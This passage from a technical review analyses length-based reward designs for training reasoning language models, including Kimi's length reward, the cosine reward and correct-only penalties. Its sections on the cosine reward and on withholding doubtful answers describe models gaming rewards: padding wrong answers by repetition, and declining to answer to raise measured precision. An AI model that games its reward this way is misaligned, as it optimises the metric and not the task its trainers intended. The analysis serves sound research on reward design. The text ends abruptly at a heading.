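- Model merging averages the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-reasoning one, without any further training.
- Shortest rejection sampling draws eight responses to each question and fine-tunes the model on the shortest correct one. In the comparison, the team applied this to the merged model.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses, a preferred one and a rejected one. The preferred response was the shortest correct one. The rejected responses were longer ones that were either wrong or correct but 1.5 times as long.

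The DPO pairs have the same asymmetry as the length reward, since they count a wrong answer against the model only if it is longer than the preferred one.

The model from the long2short reinforcement learning stage averaged 60.8% on AIME 2024 over eight runs, using 3,272 tokens per response. The team concludes that this stage used tokens more efficiently than merging or DPO. It plots the results for merging, merging with rejection sampling, and DPO on a chart of accuracy against length without printing their values, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences between them. The team's shortest model scored 88.2% on MATH-500 with about as many tokens as other short models.

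These results show that a model can do well at competition mathematics with short responses, but not how much the length reward contributed. The winning method combined a selected checkpoint, more reinforcement learning, the length reward and a lower limit on response length, and the team did not remove them one at a time. The most useful comparison would have been a run with the lower limit and no length reward. Without that run, we cannot rule out that the limit caused most of the shortening.

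The main results for the short version of Kimi k1.5 are even harder to attribute to the length penalty, because that model also went through supervised fine-tuning and distillation, in which a short-reasoning model learns from a long-reasoning one. The short version scored 1.6 points lower than the long one on MATH-500 (94.6% against 96.2%) and 16.7 points lower on AIME, the harder test (60.8% against 77.5%). This fits the pattern that short reasoning lowers accuracy most on hard problems, whichever part of the training made the reasoning short.

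### Moonshot's later rule

A year later, Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) reported that models trained under strict token budgets often could not make good use of larger ones. They kept truncating their reasoning on complex problems even when they had tokens to spare. The team calls this length-overfitting.

Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between two training phases. In one, the model trains on correctness alone, up to the maximum length. In the other, each problem has a token budget, and correct answers that exceed it get no reward if the group's pass rate is at or above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the budget is 4,000 tokens. If a group has correct answers of 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens and one wrong answer, the pass rate is 75%, so the 6,000-token answer gets 0. If only the 6,000-token answer is correct, the pass rate is 25%, so that answer keeps its full reward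 of 1.

Wrong answers earn 0 at any length, so Toggle penalises length only in correct answers. The Kimi Team sets each budget once, at a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct responses at the start of training. Wrong answers therefore cannot shift the budget. The model also gains nothing by shortening a response that is already within budget. The threshold delays the penalty for each problem separately, whereas the delayed start did so for the whole run. Toggle is harsher in one respect, because a correct answer just over its budget earns 0, the same as a wrong one.

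Toggle shortened the output of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot reasoning model, by 25% to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. The team tested the rule as a whole, so the reduction cannot be attributed specifically to exempting wrong answers. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common in the chains of thought. When the team trained only on mathematics and programming, responses also became shorter on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two tests that cover other subjects, with a marginal loss of accuracy.

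## The cosine reward: shorter when right, longer when wrong

Kimi k1.5's length reward penalises wrong answers for being long. About two weeks after its release, *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reward that gives the longest wrong answers a higher score than the shortest ones. The reason is that a model that is unlikely to be right should keep reasoning instead of stopping early. Among correct answers, the shortest still get the highest reward.

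### The formula

The cosine reward is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Among correct answers, shorter ones get a higher reward, while among wrong answers, longer ones do. A response that reaches the token limit gets a separate fixed penalty.

Yeo and colleagues chose a cosine curve because it is smooth and easy to tune. For a response of length ℓ and a limit of L tokens, the formula that matches their definitions is

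R = r_L + ½(r₀ − r_L)(1 + cos(πℓ/L))

Here r₀ is the reward at length zero and r_L is the reward just short of the limit. Correct and wrong answers have their own values of each. In most of the published runs, the reward for a correct answer falls from 2 to 1 as the response lengthens, the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0, and a response that reaches the limit gets −10. With the main limit of 14,336 tokens, the rewards are:

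| Length | Tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| A quarter of the limit | 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| Half | 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| Three quarters | 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under the limit | 14,335 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| At the limit | 14,336 | −10.00 | −10.00 |

Unlike Kimi's length reward, this one depends only on the response itself and a fixed limit, not on the other responses in the group.

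However, a very long wrong answer earns 10 points more than a very short wrong one, and only 1 point less than a correct answer of the same length.

### When padding pays

Suppose the model can add tokens that do nothing for its chance of success, p. Write u for ½(1 + cos(πℓ/L)), which falls from 1 to 0 as the response grows. A correct answer earns 1 + u and a wrong one earns −10u, so the average reward is

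p(1 + u) − 10(1 − p)u = p − (10 − 11p)u

Padding lowers u, which raises the average reward whenever 10 − 11p is positive, that is, when p is below 10/11 (about 91%). This threshold is the same at every length because both rewards follow the same curve. It is so high because extra length can raise the reward for a wrong answer by up to 10 points but lower the reward for a correct one by at most 1.

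The next table shows how much the average reward changes when a model pads a response from a quarter of the limit to three quarters.

| Chance of a correct answer | Change in average reward |
|---|---|
| 10% | +6.29 |
| 50% | +3.18 |
| 80% | +0.85 |
| 95% | −0.32 |
| 100% | −0.71 |

The model therefore has the strongest incentive to pad its responses on the hardest problems. It has an incentive to be brief only when it is nearly certain to be right, and that incentive is much weaker.

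The cosine reward does remove the incentive to guess. In the earlier hard-problem example, a guess that used 5% of the limit was right 5% of the time, and a long attempt that used 85% was right 20% of the time. Under the cosine reward, the guess averages −9.34 and the long attempt −0.23. But a long attempt no more accurate than the guess would still average −0.46. Of the 9.1-point gap between the guess and the long attempt, about 8.9 points come from length alone and only 0.24 from higher accuracy.

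The penalty at the limit discourages padding all the way to the end. If p is 50%, stretching a response from three quarters of the limit to just under it gains 0.66 points. Overrunning loses about ten points, so the extra padding raises the expected reward only if the risk of an overrun is below about 6%. A model that cannot control its length closely does better to stop well short of the limit.

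A trainer might still accept these incentives because they keep the model making long attempts on hard problems, and some of the extra tokens will be real reasoning that raises p. But a wrong answer earns the same reward whether the extra tokens are real reasoning or filler.

### The training runs

Yeo and colleagues first fine-tuned two models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on correct solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, so that they would write long chains of thought. They then trained the models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, the dataset from which MATH-500 comes.

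They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which predates GRPO, for the reinforcement learning. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward and uses that prediction as the baseline, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean reward. The context window, which holds both the problem and the response, was 16,384 tokens, leaving 14,336 for the response.

When the reward depended only on correctness, both models' responses grew longer until many exceeded the context window, and training accuracy then fell. Response length fluctuated more for Llama than for Qwen. The share of responses that exceeded the window levelled off below 100%, probably because the window acted as an implicit length penalty, but this happened too late to keep accuracy from falling.

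With the cosine reward, Llama's response length and training accuracy were much steadier, and its scores on four test sets improved. For Qwen, Yeo and colleagues report no scores from the correctness-only run because training broke down. The run with the cosine reward and a repetition penalty raised accuracy on all four tests:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
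| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 24.4% | 26.9% |
| TheoremQA (applying theorems in mathematics, science and finance) | 42.2% | 45.4% |
| 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro | 38.5% | 40.6% |

It is odd that a reward of this shape steadies the length, because it favoured longer responses for both models on problems like those in MATH-500. Before reinforcement learning, Llama solved about half of MATH-500 and Qwen 84%, both below the 91% threshold. The gain from padding falls linearly as the success rate p rises, so the average success rate determines the average incentive.

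The −10 penalty at the length limit is the more likely reason training stabilised. In the correctness-only runs, a response that overran the window earned 0, the same as any other wrong answer, so overrunning carried no extra penalty. Under the cosine reward, a response that overruns scores up to 10 points lower than a wrong answer that stops in time. Yeo and colleagues introduced the curve and the limit penalty together, so we can't tell from their comparison how much the curve contributed. Adding the limit penalty to the plain correctness reward might have stabilised training just as well.

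### Changing the values

Yeo and colleagues also varied the rewards for Llama. In one run, the reward for a correct answer rose from 0 to 10 with length, while wrong answers earned 0 at any length. With these values, padding raises the expected reward whenever the success rate is above zero. Responses grew sharply longer, and test scores fell because the model became worse at finishing within the context window. This run also had no extra penalty for reaching the length limit, so the reversed reward for correct answers may not be the only cause.

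Two other runs kept the usual rewards for wrong answers but raised the reward for correct ones, which fell with length from 6 to 5 in one run and from 10 to 9 in the other. Responses became longer when correct answers earned less. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as learned risk aversion, where a model keeps thinking if it isn't sure enough of its answer. At very short lengths, answering has a positive expected reward only if the model is right more than 83% of the time under the usual values, 62.5% in the first variant and 50% in the second.

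This explanation is incomplete. Every response must end in a correct answer, a wrong answer or an overrun, so the relevant comparison is between answering now and answering later, not between answering and a reward of zero. On that comparison, the threshold for padding is 10/11 in all three cases, since the ranges are always 10 and 1. A higher reward for correct answers should even strengthen the incentive for useful thinking. Another possible cause is that PPO implementations commonly rescale advantages to a standard size. When correct answers earn much more than wrong ones, rescaling shrinks the effect of the length bonus for wrong answers.

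The reward for an answer of a given length also depends on the length limit. Yeo and colleagues trained with windows of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on the same number of samples, and the middle window gave the best accuracy. They conclude that a model needs more training to learn to use a larger window. But a wrong answer of 3,000 tokens earned −5.2 with the middle window and −9.0 with the largest, where it took up a smaller share of the limit. The largest window therefore gave a stronger incentive to lengthen wrong answers, which could also have hurt accuracy.

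### Padding by repetition

With enough training, the model earned the length bonus on hard questions by repeating itself to lengthen its chain of thought, instead of learning to solve the problem. Yeo and colleagues also counted how often the word "alternatively," appeared, as a rough measure of branching, in which the model tries a different approach. The count fell as training went on, even though the responses were getting longer.

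They found that the problem was worse when training accuracy was low, because the cosine reward then put more upward pressure on length. The formula predicts this, because it makes the incentive to pad more than seven times as strong at a success rate of 10% as at 80%.

Their remedy is a penalty on repeated n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The trainer scans the response for runs of 40 tokens that have already appeared and gives each token in the later copy −0.05. The first occurrence gets no penalty, and a token that belongs to several repeated runs gets −0.05 only once.

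The penalty for a repeated token is about 45 times the most that token can gain as padding. The reward for a wrong answer rises fastest at half the length limit, where each extra token adds about 0.0011 points. Copying a 400-token passage once gains at most 0.44 points and loses 20.

Yeo and colleagues found the penalty most effective when they applied it to the repeated tokens rather than as one deduction at the end of the response. The placement affects how much each token is penalized. In PPO, each token's advantage includes the rewards that come after it, and a discount factor γ multiplies a reward that comes k tokens later by γ to the power k. Without discounting (γ = 1), all 20 points in the example count against every token before the copy, including any sound reasoning. With γ = 0.99, the first token of the copy is penalized by about 4.9 points, but one 500 tokens earlier is penalized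 by only 0.03.

The same discount would ruin the correctness reward, which arrives only once, at the end. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 2 counts for about 0.0001 a thousand tokens earlier, so the steps that led to the answer get almost no credit. Yeo and colleagues therefore gave each reward its own discount factor and compared several combinations on Llama:

| Discount on correctness | Discount on repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
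|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5% | 2.1% | 19.5% | 30.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

Discounting correctness did the most damage. With a discount of 0.99, the model scored lower on every test than it had at the start. It also branched more often, abandoning each approach when no answer came quickly, so frequent use of "alternatively," is not by itself a sign of good reasoning. For repetition, the table supports a mild discount of 0.999. The stronger discount of 0.99, used in several other experiments, did worse than no discount on three of the four tests.

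In a direct comparison, adding the repetition penalty to the cosine reward shortened Llama's responses and raised its test scores. But the penalty catches only verbatim repetition, so filler that never repeats 40 tokens in a row still gets the full length bonus. Shorter n-grams could catch looser repetition, but mathematics legitimately reuses many short phrases and expressions. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) deals with this by penalising a response only when the share of repeated n-grams exceeds a threshold, above which the penalty grows in proportion.

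### Phi-4-reasoning-plus

Microsoft published a milder version of the cosine reward in April 2025. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, describe a 14-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from more than 1.4 million examples written by OpenAI's o3-mini. A short phase of GRPO on mathematics problems then turned it into Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The reward in that phase varies with length only in two places:

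| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1,851 | 1.00 | −0.75 |
| 3,702 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 25,600 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 28,672 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| 31,744 (the limit) | 0.50 | −0.50 |

This part of the reward rises with length for wrong answers up to 3,702 tokens, falls with length for correct answers beyond 25,600, and is otherwise unaffected by length. Padding within the first 3,702 tokens therefore raises the expected reward at any success rate below 100%, but by at most half a point. Every correct answer scores at least one point more than every wrong one, which is twice the size of either length effect. In the reward designed by Yeo and colleagues, the length effect for wrong answers was ten times the smallest gap between right and wrong answers.

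A separate term penalises 5-grams that occur more than five times, with a weight of 1/13, against 8/13 for the reward in the table. A response that repeats a ten-word sentence throughout loses at most about 0.08 points, while lengthening a wrong answer from near zero to 3,702 tokens gains 0.31, so the penalty is too weak to deter padding in short wrong answers. It matters more in a group where every response is long and wrong, because GRPO then magnifies even small differences in repetition.

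Abdin and colleagues trained for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. AIME 2025 accuracy rose from 63.1% to 78.0%, averaged over 50 runs, and accuracy on the February 2025 HMMT rose from 43.8% to 53.6%. Responses became about 1.5 times as long on average across the reasoning tests. The extra length did not improve overall accuracy on calendar planning, mazes and two other kinds of puzzle. AIME 2024 accuracy also rose, from 74.6% to 81.3%, but the team had used that test to choose which checkpoint to keep.

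Wrong answers grew faster than correct ones during training. Abdin and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which encourages the model to think longer when its answer is wrong. But the bonus for length stops at 3,702 tokens, so it cannot explain growth beyond that, and they also report that more and more responses ran into the limit of about 31,000 tokens. Wrong answers tend to be longer under any reward, so the length term may have contributed little to the gap. There was also no run without that term, so the gains in accuracy may have come from rewarding correctness alone.

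The treatment of overruns may have mattered more. A response that Phi's trainer cuts off at the limit gets −0.5, the same as a long wrong answer that ends normally. Phi's reward lacks the original design's heavy extra penalty for overruns, so a failing response does not score lower for running past the limit.

### Versions from 2026

In *Logics-STEM*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) train an Alibaba model without length pressure on correct answers. They add a length score to the correctness reward, and correct answers get the full score of 1 whatever their length. For wrong answers, the score rises linearly from 0 at a minimum length to 1 at a maximum. They then multiply the score by a factor that shrinks as the response repeats more n-grams.

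On its own, this score would reward padding at any success rate below 100%. Multiplying it by the repetition factor limits that. A wrong answer that doubles its length score from 0.4 to 0.8 by repeating itself raises its total score only if the repetition factor stays above one half. The trainer also discards responses that exceed the maximum length and groups whose average score is below 0.1. The second rule should remove most groups with no correct answer.

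Accuracy was higher with the length and repetition terms than without them on all six tests. The gain was 4.0 points on HMMT 2025, 2.5 on a Chinese science test and 2.1 on AIME 2025, but only 0.2 on AIME 2024. With 30 problems and 16 attempts at each, the AIME 2025 gain is about 10 correct answers out of 480. The team introduced the two terms together, so the benefit could come from longer attempts on hard problems, less repetition, or both.

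A second 2026 design keeps the cosine curve but reverses it for correct answers. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards*, trained Geo-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model that matches a street-level panorama to one of five satellite images. As a response lengthens to 2,048 tokens, the length reward rises from 0 to 0.5 if the answer is correct and from −1 to 0 if it is wrong. In the run by Yeo and colleagues in which length exploded, only correct answers earned more for being longer.

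Geo-R1's responses did grow until they often hit the limit, also 2,048 tokens, but then became shorter again. The final model averaged 379 tokens per response and 82.4% accuracy, while the fine-tuned model it started from averaged 1,128 tokens, with much duplicated text, and 23.1% accuracy. Xu and colleagues credit the length reward and a repetition penalty with keeping responses concise, but the length reward cannot have done so, because it favours longer responses all the way to the limit. At 379 tokens, a correct answer earns only about 0.04 of a possible 0.5 points. The repetition penalty and the hard limit are more likely causes, since a response cut off before it gives an answer loses a full point on accuracy.

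*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) changes what decides the direction of the length term. For each question, it compares the accuracy of short and long responses and sets

R = r + d·ℓ/L

where d is +1 if the long responses are more accurate, −1 if the short ones are, and 0 if they are equally accurate. The term applies to right and wrong answers alike, so it is not a correctness-conditioned penalty. It removes the bonus for length on questions that the model fails equally often at any length, which is where the cosine reward makes padding most profitable. On a question where d is +1, padding still pays, and a wrong answer that fills the limit earns 1.0, almost as much as the 1.1 for a correct answer a tenth as long.

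## Two correct-only penalties: Arora and Zanette, and GRPO-LEAD

Kimi k1.5 penalises wrong answers for being long, while the cosine reward gives them a bonus for it. A third option is to ignore the length of wrong answers. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) did this in February 2025, the same month as the cosine reward. Two months later, *GRPO-LEAD* (Zhang and Zuo, 2025) started from a similar rule and then gave every wrong answer a fixed reward of −1.

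### Length measured against other correct answers

Arora and Zanette use the reward

R = r·(1 − α·σ(z)), with z = (ℓ − μ) / s

Here r is the correctness reward and ℓ is the response's length. μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct responses to the same problem, so z is how many standard deviations the response's length is above or below that mean. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a number between 0 and 1. It is 0.27 at one standard deviation below the mean, 0.5 at the mean and 0.73 at one above. The weight α, which must be below 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

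Standardising the length keeps a long answer to a hard problem from being penalised more than a short answer to an easy one. The sigmoid keeps the penalty below α even for an abnormally long response, so every correct answer earns more than 1 − α and outscores every wrong one, which earns 0.

The baseline for each rollout is the average reward of the other rollouts in its group, which is why researchers call it a leave-one-out baseline:

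Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (average reward of the other n − 1 rollouts)

This equals the rollout's distance from the group mean, multiplied by n/(n − 1). Arora and Zanette do not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, because length and accuracy both fell sharply when they did. With α = 0.2, a group of four might look like this:

| Response | z | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | −1.22 | 0.955 | +0.37 |
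| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0 | 0.900 | +0.30 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | +1.22 | 0.845 | +0.23 |
| Wrong, any length | | 0 | −0.90 |

The scale here depends only on the lengths of correct answers, so one unusually short or long incorrect answer can't change the rewards for correct ones, as it can under Kimi's rule. But because the scale is purely relative, correct answers of 2,990, 3,000 and 3,010 tokens would receive the same three rewards, and the penalty keeps favouring the shortest answer however little there is left to cut.

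The reward does little to encourage guessing on hard problems. Length can change a correct answer's reward by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α), which is 1.25 at α = 0.2 and 1.67 at α = 0.4. In the earlier hard-problem example, long reasoning was four times as likely to succeed as a guess, so its expected reward is higher at either value of α.

The risk is greater on easier problems, where a shorter attempt is nearly as accurate. Suppose α is 0.4 and responses one standard deviation longer than average are right 90% of the time. Responses one standard deviation shorter than average then receive a higher average reward as long as they are right at least 72% of the time.

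### What the optimality proof covers

Arora and Zanette prove that the best possible model under this kind of objective answers every problem correctly, using the shortest correct response. They assume that each problem has a fixed list of possible responses, at least one of them correct, and that the model can assign any probabilities to the responses, separately for each problem. They also assume a fixed penalty that rises with length and stays between 0 and 1.

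Under these assumptions, moving probability from a wrong response to a correct one always raises the average reward, so the optimal model never gives a wrong answer. Moving probability from a longer correct response to the shortest one also raises the average reward.

In this setup, the model can choose any response for each problem, so it can put all its probability on a bare correct answer without reasoning. This leaves out the risk that a length penalty poses for a real model, which reasons to find the answer and may be less likely to find it in a shorter attempt.

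The argument also works for a uniform penalty with a weight below 1, because correct answers would still earn more than 0 and wrong ones at most 0, so the optimum would be the same. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer a correct-only penalty. Another gap, which Arora and Zanette acknowledge, is that their actual penalty is not a fixed function, since μ and s come from the model's own samples.

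### Accuracy and length at each weight

Arora and Zanette trained two reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used 3,200 mathematics problems with numerical answers, eight rollouts per problem, a limit of 32,000 tokens and only 100 training steps. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy and average token count, and the results for the trained versions are averages over three runs. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems.

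| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.3%, 12,837 | 93.2%, 4,086 | 92.0%, 1,547 |
| α = 0 | 54.1%, 11,800 | 92.7%, 3,416 | 92.6%, 1,271 |
| α = 0.05 | 51.8%, 11,328 | 91.2%, 2,976 | 90.7%, 746 |
| α = 0.1 | 53.0%, 10,802 | 91.0%, 2,568 | 90.3%, 528 |
| α = 0.2 | 52.3%, 9,410 | 89.1%, 2,121 | 87.2%, 263 |
| α = 0.4 | 49.9%, 8,798 | 84.4%, 1,678 | 83.6%, 133 |

Responses became shorter even at α = 0, with no length penalty. Arora and Zanette traced this to their training software, which divided each response's contribution to the update by its length and so reinforced each token of a short correct answer more strongly. When they removed the division, the average reduction in length at α = 0 fell from 15% to less than 1%.

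The penalty is therefore most fairly judged against α = 0. Compared with that baseline, a weight of 0.2 cut tokens by 20% and accuracy by 1.8 points on AIME, by 38% and 3.6 points on MATH-500, and by 79% and 5.4 points on GSM8K. Both reductions were largest on GSM8K, the easiest of the three tests.

Arora and Zanette suggest that savings are larger on easy problems because the model wastes relatively more tokens on them. Before training, the standard deviation of correct-answer lengths was 36% of the mean on GSM8K and 25% on AIME. That difference seems too small to explain alone why savings were 79% on GSM8K and 20% on AIME. Another likely reason is that the model failed nearly half its AIME attempts, and the penalty did not directly penalize the length of those attempts.

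The models also wrote shorter responses on tests outside mathematics. On a logical deduction test, the larger model at α = 0.2 used 48% fewer tokens than before training, while its accuracy fell from 82.6% to 80.3%. The smaller model's accuracy fell more, from 45.0% to 31.4%, but training at α = 0 also lowered it to 39.0%, and its results varied widely between runs.

Cutting off long responses also saves tokens, without further training. When Arora and Zanette limited the original 7-billion-parameter model to 16,000 tokens on AIME, it scored 54.3% with an average of 10,467 tokens, about as good a result as training with α = 0.1. On MATH-500, the penalty was clearly better. A limit of 8,000 tokens gave 88.9% accuracy with an average of 3,316 tokens, while training with α = 0.2 gave 89.1% with 2,121.

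### An objection to standardising

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, object that standardised lengths have the same spread on every problem, so long answers to hard problems face as much pressure to get shorter as short answers to easy ones. They instead give a correct answer of ℓ tokens a reward of 1 + α/√ℓ, and a wrong answer 0. With α = 4, a correct answer of 300 tokens earns 0.068 more than one of 600, but one of 7,000 earns only 0.008 more than one of 10,000.

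Ling and colleagues also retrained the same two models with Arora and Zanette's reward. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses shortened from an average of 12,816 tokens to 9,721, and its accuracy fell from 54.7% to 48.7%. With Ling and colleagues' own reward, its responses averaged 9,056 tokens and its accuracy was 55.7%.

The objection is sound, but this comparison does not test it directly. Ling and colleagues trained only on GSM8K and limited responses to 2,000 tokens, so neither reward was ever applied to the 7,000-token answers on which the two are supposed to differ. The better AIME result must therefore come from how behavior learned on easy problems carried over to harder ones.

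### GRPO-LEAD's fixed penalty for wrong answers

Zhang and Zuo also standardise length over the correct answers to a problem, but they use an exponential function in place of the sigmoid:

- correct answer: R = e^(−αz)
- wrong answer: R = −1

They set α to 0.05. A correct answer one standard deviation shorter than average then earns 1.05, and one that is one standard deviation longer earns 0.95. That gap of 0.10 is close to the 0.09 that Arora and Zanette's reward gives at α = 0.2, so the two weights are not comparable as they stand. (A 2026 study covered later, ACOER, tests an altered version of the GRPO-LEAD formula.)

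The first version of the reward gave wrong answers 0. Zhang and Zuo found that training with a right-or-wrong reward raised average accuracy but tended to lower the number of questions the model got right in every sample. This drop occurred even without a length reward, though adding one sped it up. They attribute it to guessing, since when tokens are limited, a guess has some chance of earning a reward, while a response that runs out of tokens has none.

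Guessing is a plausible cause, but a small loss of reliability on easy questions would produce the same pattern. A model that is right 90% of the time on a question gets all 32 samples right only about 3% of the time.

To measure the effect of each change, Zhang and Zuo trained a 7-billion-parameter model in four ways, for about 200 steps each. They started with plain GRPO, then added the length reward, then a weighting by difficulty, and finally the −1. They report that the −1 improved both accuracy and precision (the share of given answers that are correct).

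The difficulty weighting complicates this result. At a pass rate of one in eight, it multiplies positive advantages by about 1.5 and negative ones by about 0.65. Failures on hard problems therefore count for less in the update, which works against the −1 penalty meant to deter them. The ablation does not test that penalty with the length reward alone.

Zhang and Zuo also trained a 14-billion-parameter model, but they removed the length reward for the last 140 steps to deal with repetitive output, so that model's final scores are weak evidence about the length reward.

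### When the −1 changes the model's choice

Zhang and Zuo argue that a reward of −1 for wrong answers deters guessing because it makes the expected reward positive only when the chance of success exceeds 50%. This is correct if length is ignored, since a response that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average.

But if the model must always answer, it makes no difference whether the expected reward is positive, because the approach with the higher p earns more with or without the −1. In the hard-problem example, a guess is right 5% of the time and long reasoning 20%. They average 0.05 and 0.20 without the −1, and −0.9 and −0.6 with it, so long reasoning is better in both cases.

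The −1 does matter once length enters the reward. Take the simple linear form, with w as the length weight and L as the share of the token limit used:

p(1 − wL) − (1 − p) = 2p(1 − (w/2)L) − 1

Doubling a reward and subtracting 1 does not change which option is best. Scoring wrong answers −1 therefore favors the same option as scoring them 0 and halving the length weight. More generally, a penalty of k for every wrong answer effectively divides the length weight by 1 + k.

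Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 halves the length penalty's weight relative to the gap between right and wrong answers, which can change whether short or long attempts earn more on average. Suppose a short attempt uses 5% of the limit and is right 60% of the time, while a long one uses 85% and is right 75% of the time. At w = 0.3, the short attempt averages 0.59 and the long one 0.56 if wrong answers earn 0. If wrong answers earn −1, the short attempt averages 0.19 and the long one 0.31. The −1 therefore favors longer reasoning, even though both attempts succeed more than half the time.

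The result carries over almost exactly to the exponential form that Zhang and Zuo use:

p·e^(−αz) − (1 − p) = 2p·e^(−(α/2)z)·cosh(αz/2) − 1

Apart from the last factor, this is again the original reward with α halved. The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, is 1 at zero and rises slowly at first. At α = 0.05, it is below 1.003 for any answer within three standard deviations of the average, so it has almost no effect. It would matter with a much larger α, because even a very long correct answer still avoids the −1. The length penalty can therefore never cancel more than half of an average correct answer's advantage over a wrong one.

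When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, giving wrong answers −1 instead of 0 about halves the pressure to shorten in groups with both right and wrong answers. In a group with two correct answers, rewarded 1.05 and 0.95, and two wrong ones, the correct answers' advantages differ by 0.20 if wrong answers earn 0 and by 0.10 if they earn −1. When every answer is correct, the pressure to shorten stays the same because the −1 never applies. When every answer is wrong, they all earn −1, so every advantage is zero.

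The 50% threshold would matter if the model could avoid answering. Suppose a trainer gave wrong answers a reward of −1 but unfinished responses 0. With α at 0.05, finishing would then have a positive expected reward only if the chance of success were above about 50%. The exact threshold would be between 47.5% and 52.5% for answers within two standard deviations of the average length.

Under such a rule, a model with a 20% chance of being right would average −0.6 by finishing its answer, which is worse than the 0 for running out of tokens. The model could therefore raise its precision by withholding doubtful answers, without solving any more problems, and it would give up its chance of success on hard ones.

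Declining a question by running out of tokens also uses the entire token limit. A reward of 0 for an explicit "I don't know" would set the same threshold and use far fewer tokens.

### How long failed attempts remain

Under either correct-only rule, a wrong answer of 500 tokens gets the same reward as one of 15,000, so neither rule directly trains the model to stop when it is not making progress.

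Much of the possible saving comes from those failures. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), training models to prefer shorter responses cut average length by 30% to 60% with little loss of accuracy. Wrong answers were generally much longer than right ones, and shortening them produced most of the reduction.

Arora and Zanette's cutoff results support the same conclusion. Raising the limit on AIME from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens lengthened the original 7-billion-parameter model's average response by 2,370 tokens. Since no response could grow by more than about 16,000 tokens, at least 14% of responses must have run past the lower limit. Accuracy rose by only two points, so roughly six out of seven of those long responses still failed. This estimate is rough because it rests on 300 responses at each limit.

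*DLER* (2025) reports response lengths during training under a simple rule that gives 0 reward to any response over the length limit. Responses grew steadily shorter on problems where all 16 rollouts succeeded, and stayed much shorter than on problems where all 16 failed. The rule itself explains part of this gap, because most of the all-failed groups failed by exceeding the limit.

Failed attempts can become shorter even when they earn no reward for it. Arora and Zanette's 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 11,083 tokens on AIME when trained with α = 0 and 6,945 with α = 0.4. With α = 0.4, about 75% of its attempts failed. If failures are at least as long as the average response and had kept their length, they alone would have contributed about 8,360 tokens to the average, more than the 6,945 observed. The failures must therefore have shortened too, unless the large differences between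 runs explain the gap. This is probably because the same model weights produce correct and failed attempts, so training the model to check less in correct attempts also makes it check less in failed ones.

Dividing a response's advantage by its length can have the opposite effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) shows that this division weakens the signal against long failures. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.0005 in a 2,000-token answer but −0.000125 in an 8,000-token one, so training discourages each token of the shorter answer four times as strongly. This happens only when the group also contains a correct answer, since otherwise all the advantages are zero. Arora and Zanette's main runs used the same division, so their results combine this pressure towards longer failures with the spillover from shorter successes.

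Some researchers want models to write more in failed attempts. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) treats more significant text in wrong answers as a sign that the model explores when it is unsure, and reports that its reward increased the amount of such text on all four benchmarks. Longer attempts can be useful during training because they may find a solution for the model to learn from. In deployment, the user still pays for an attempt that fails. A token limit there would mainly cut failed attempts short, while a correct-only penalty acts directly on successful ones, so the two could work well together. Arora and Zanette did not measure this combination, because they tested all their penalised models at the full 32,000-token limit.

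## When group scoring turns against long correct answers

With a moderate weight, a penalty applied only to correct answers still leaves every correct answer with a higher reward than any wrong one. Training can still make a correct answer less likely, because an update reinforces an answer only if its reward is above the group's mean. When most answers in a group are correct and short, a long correct answer's reward falls below that mean.

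### Correct answers below the group's mean

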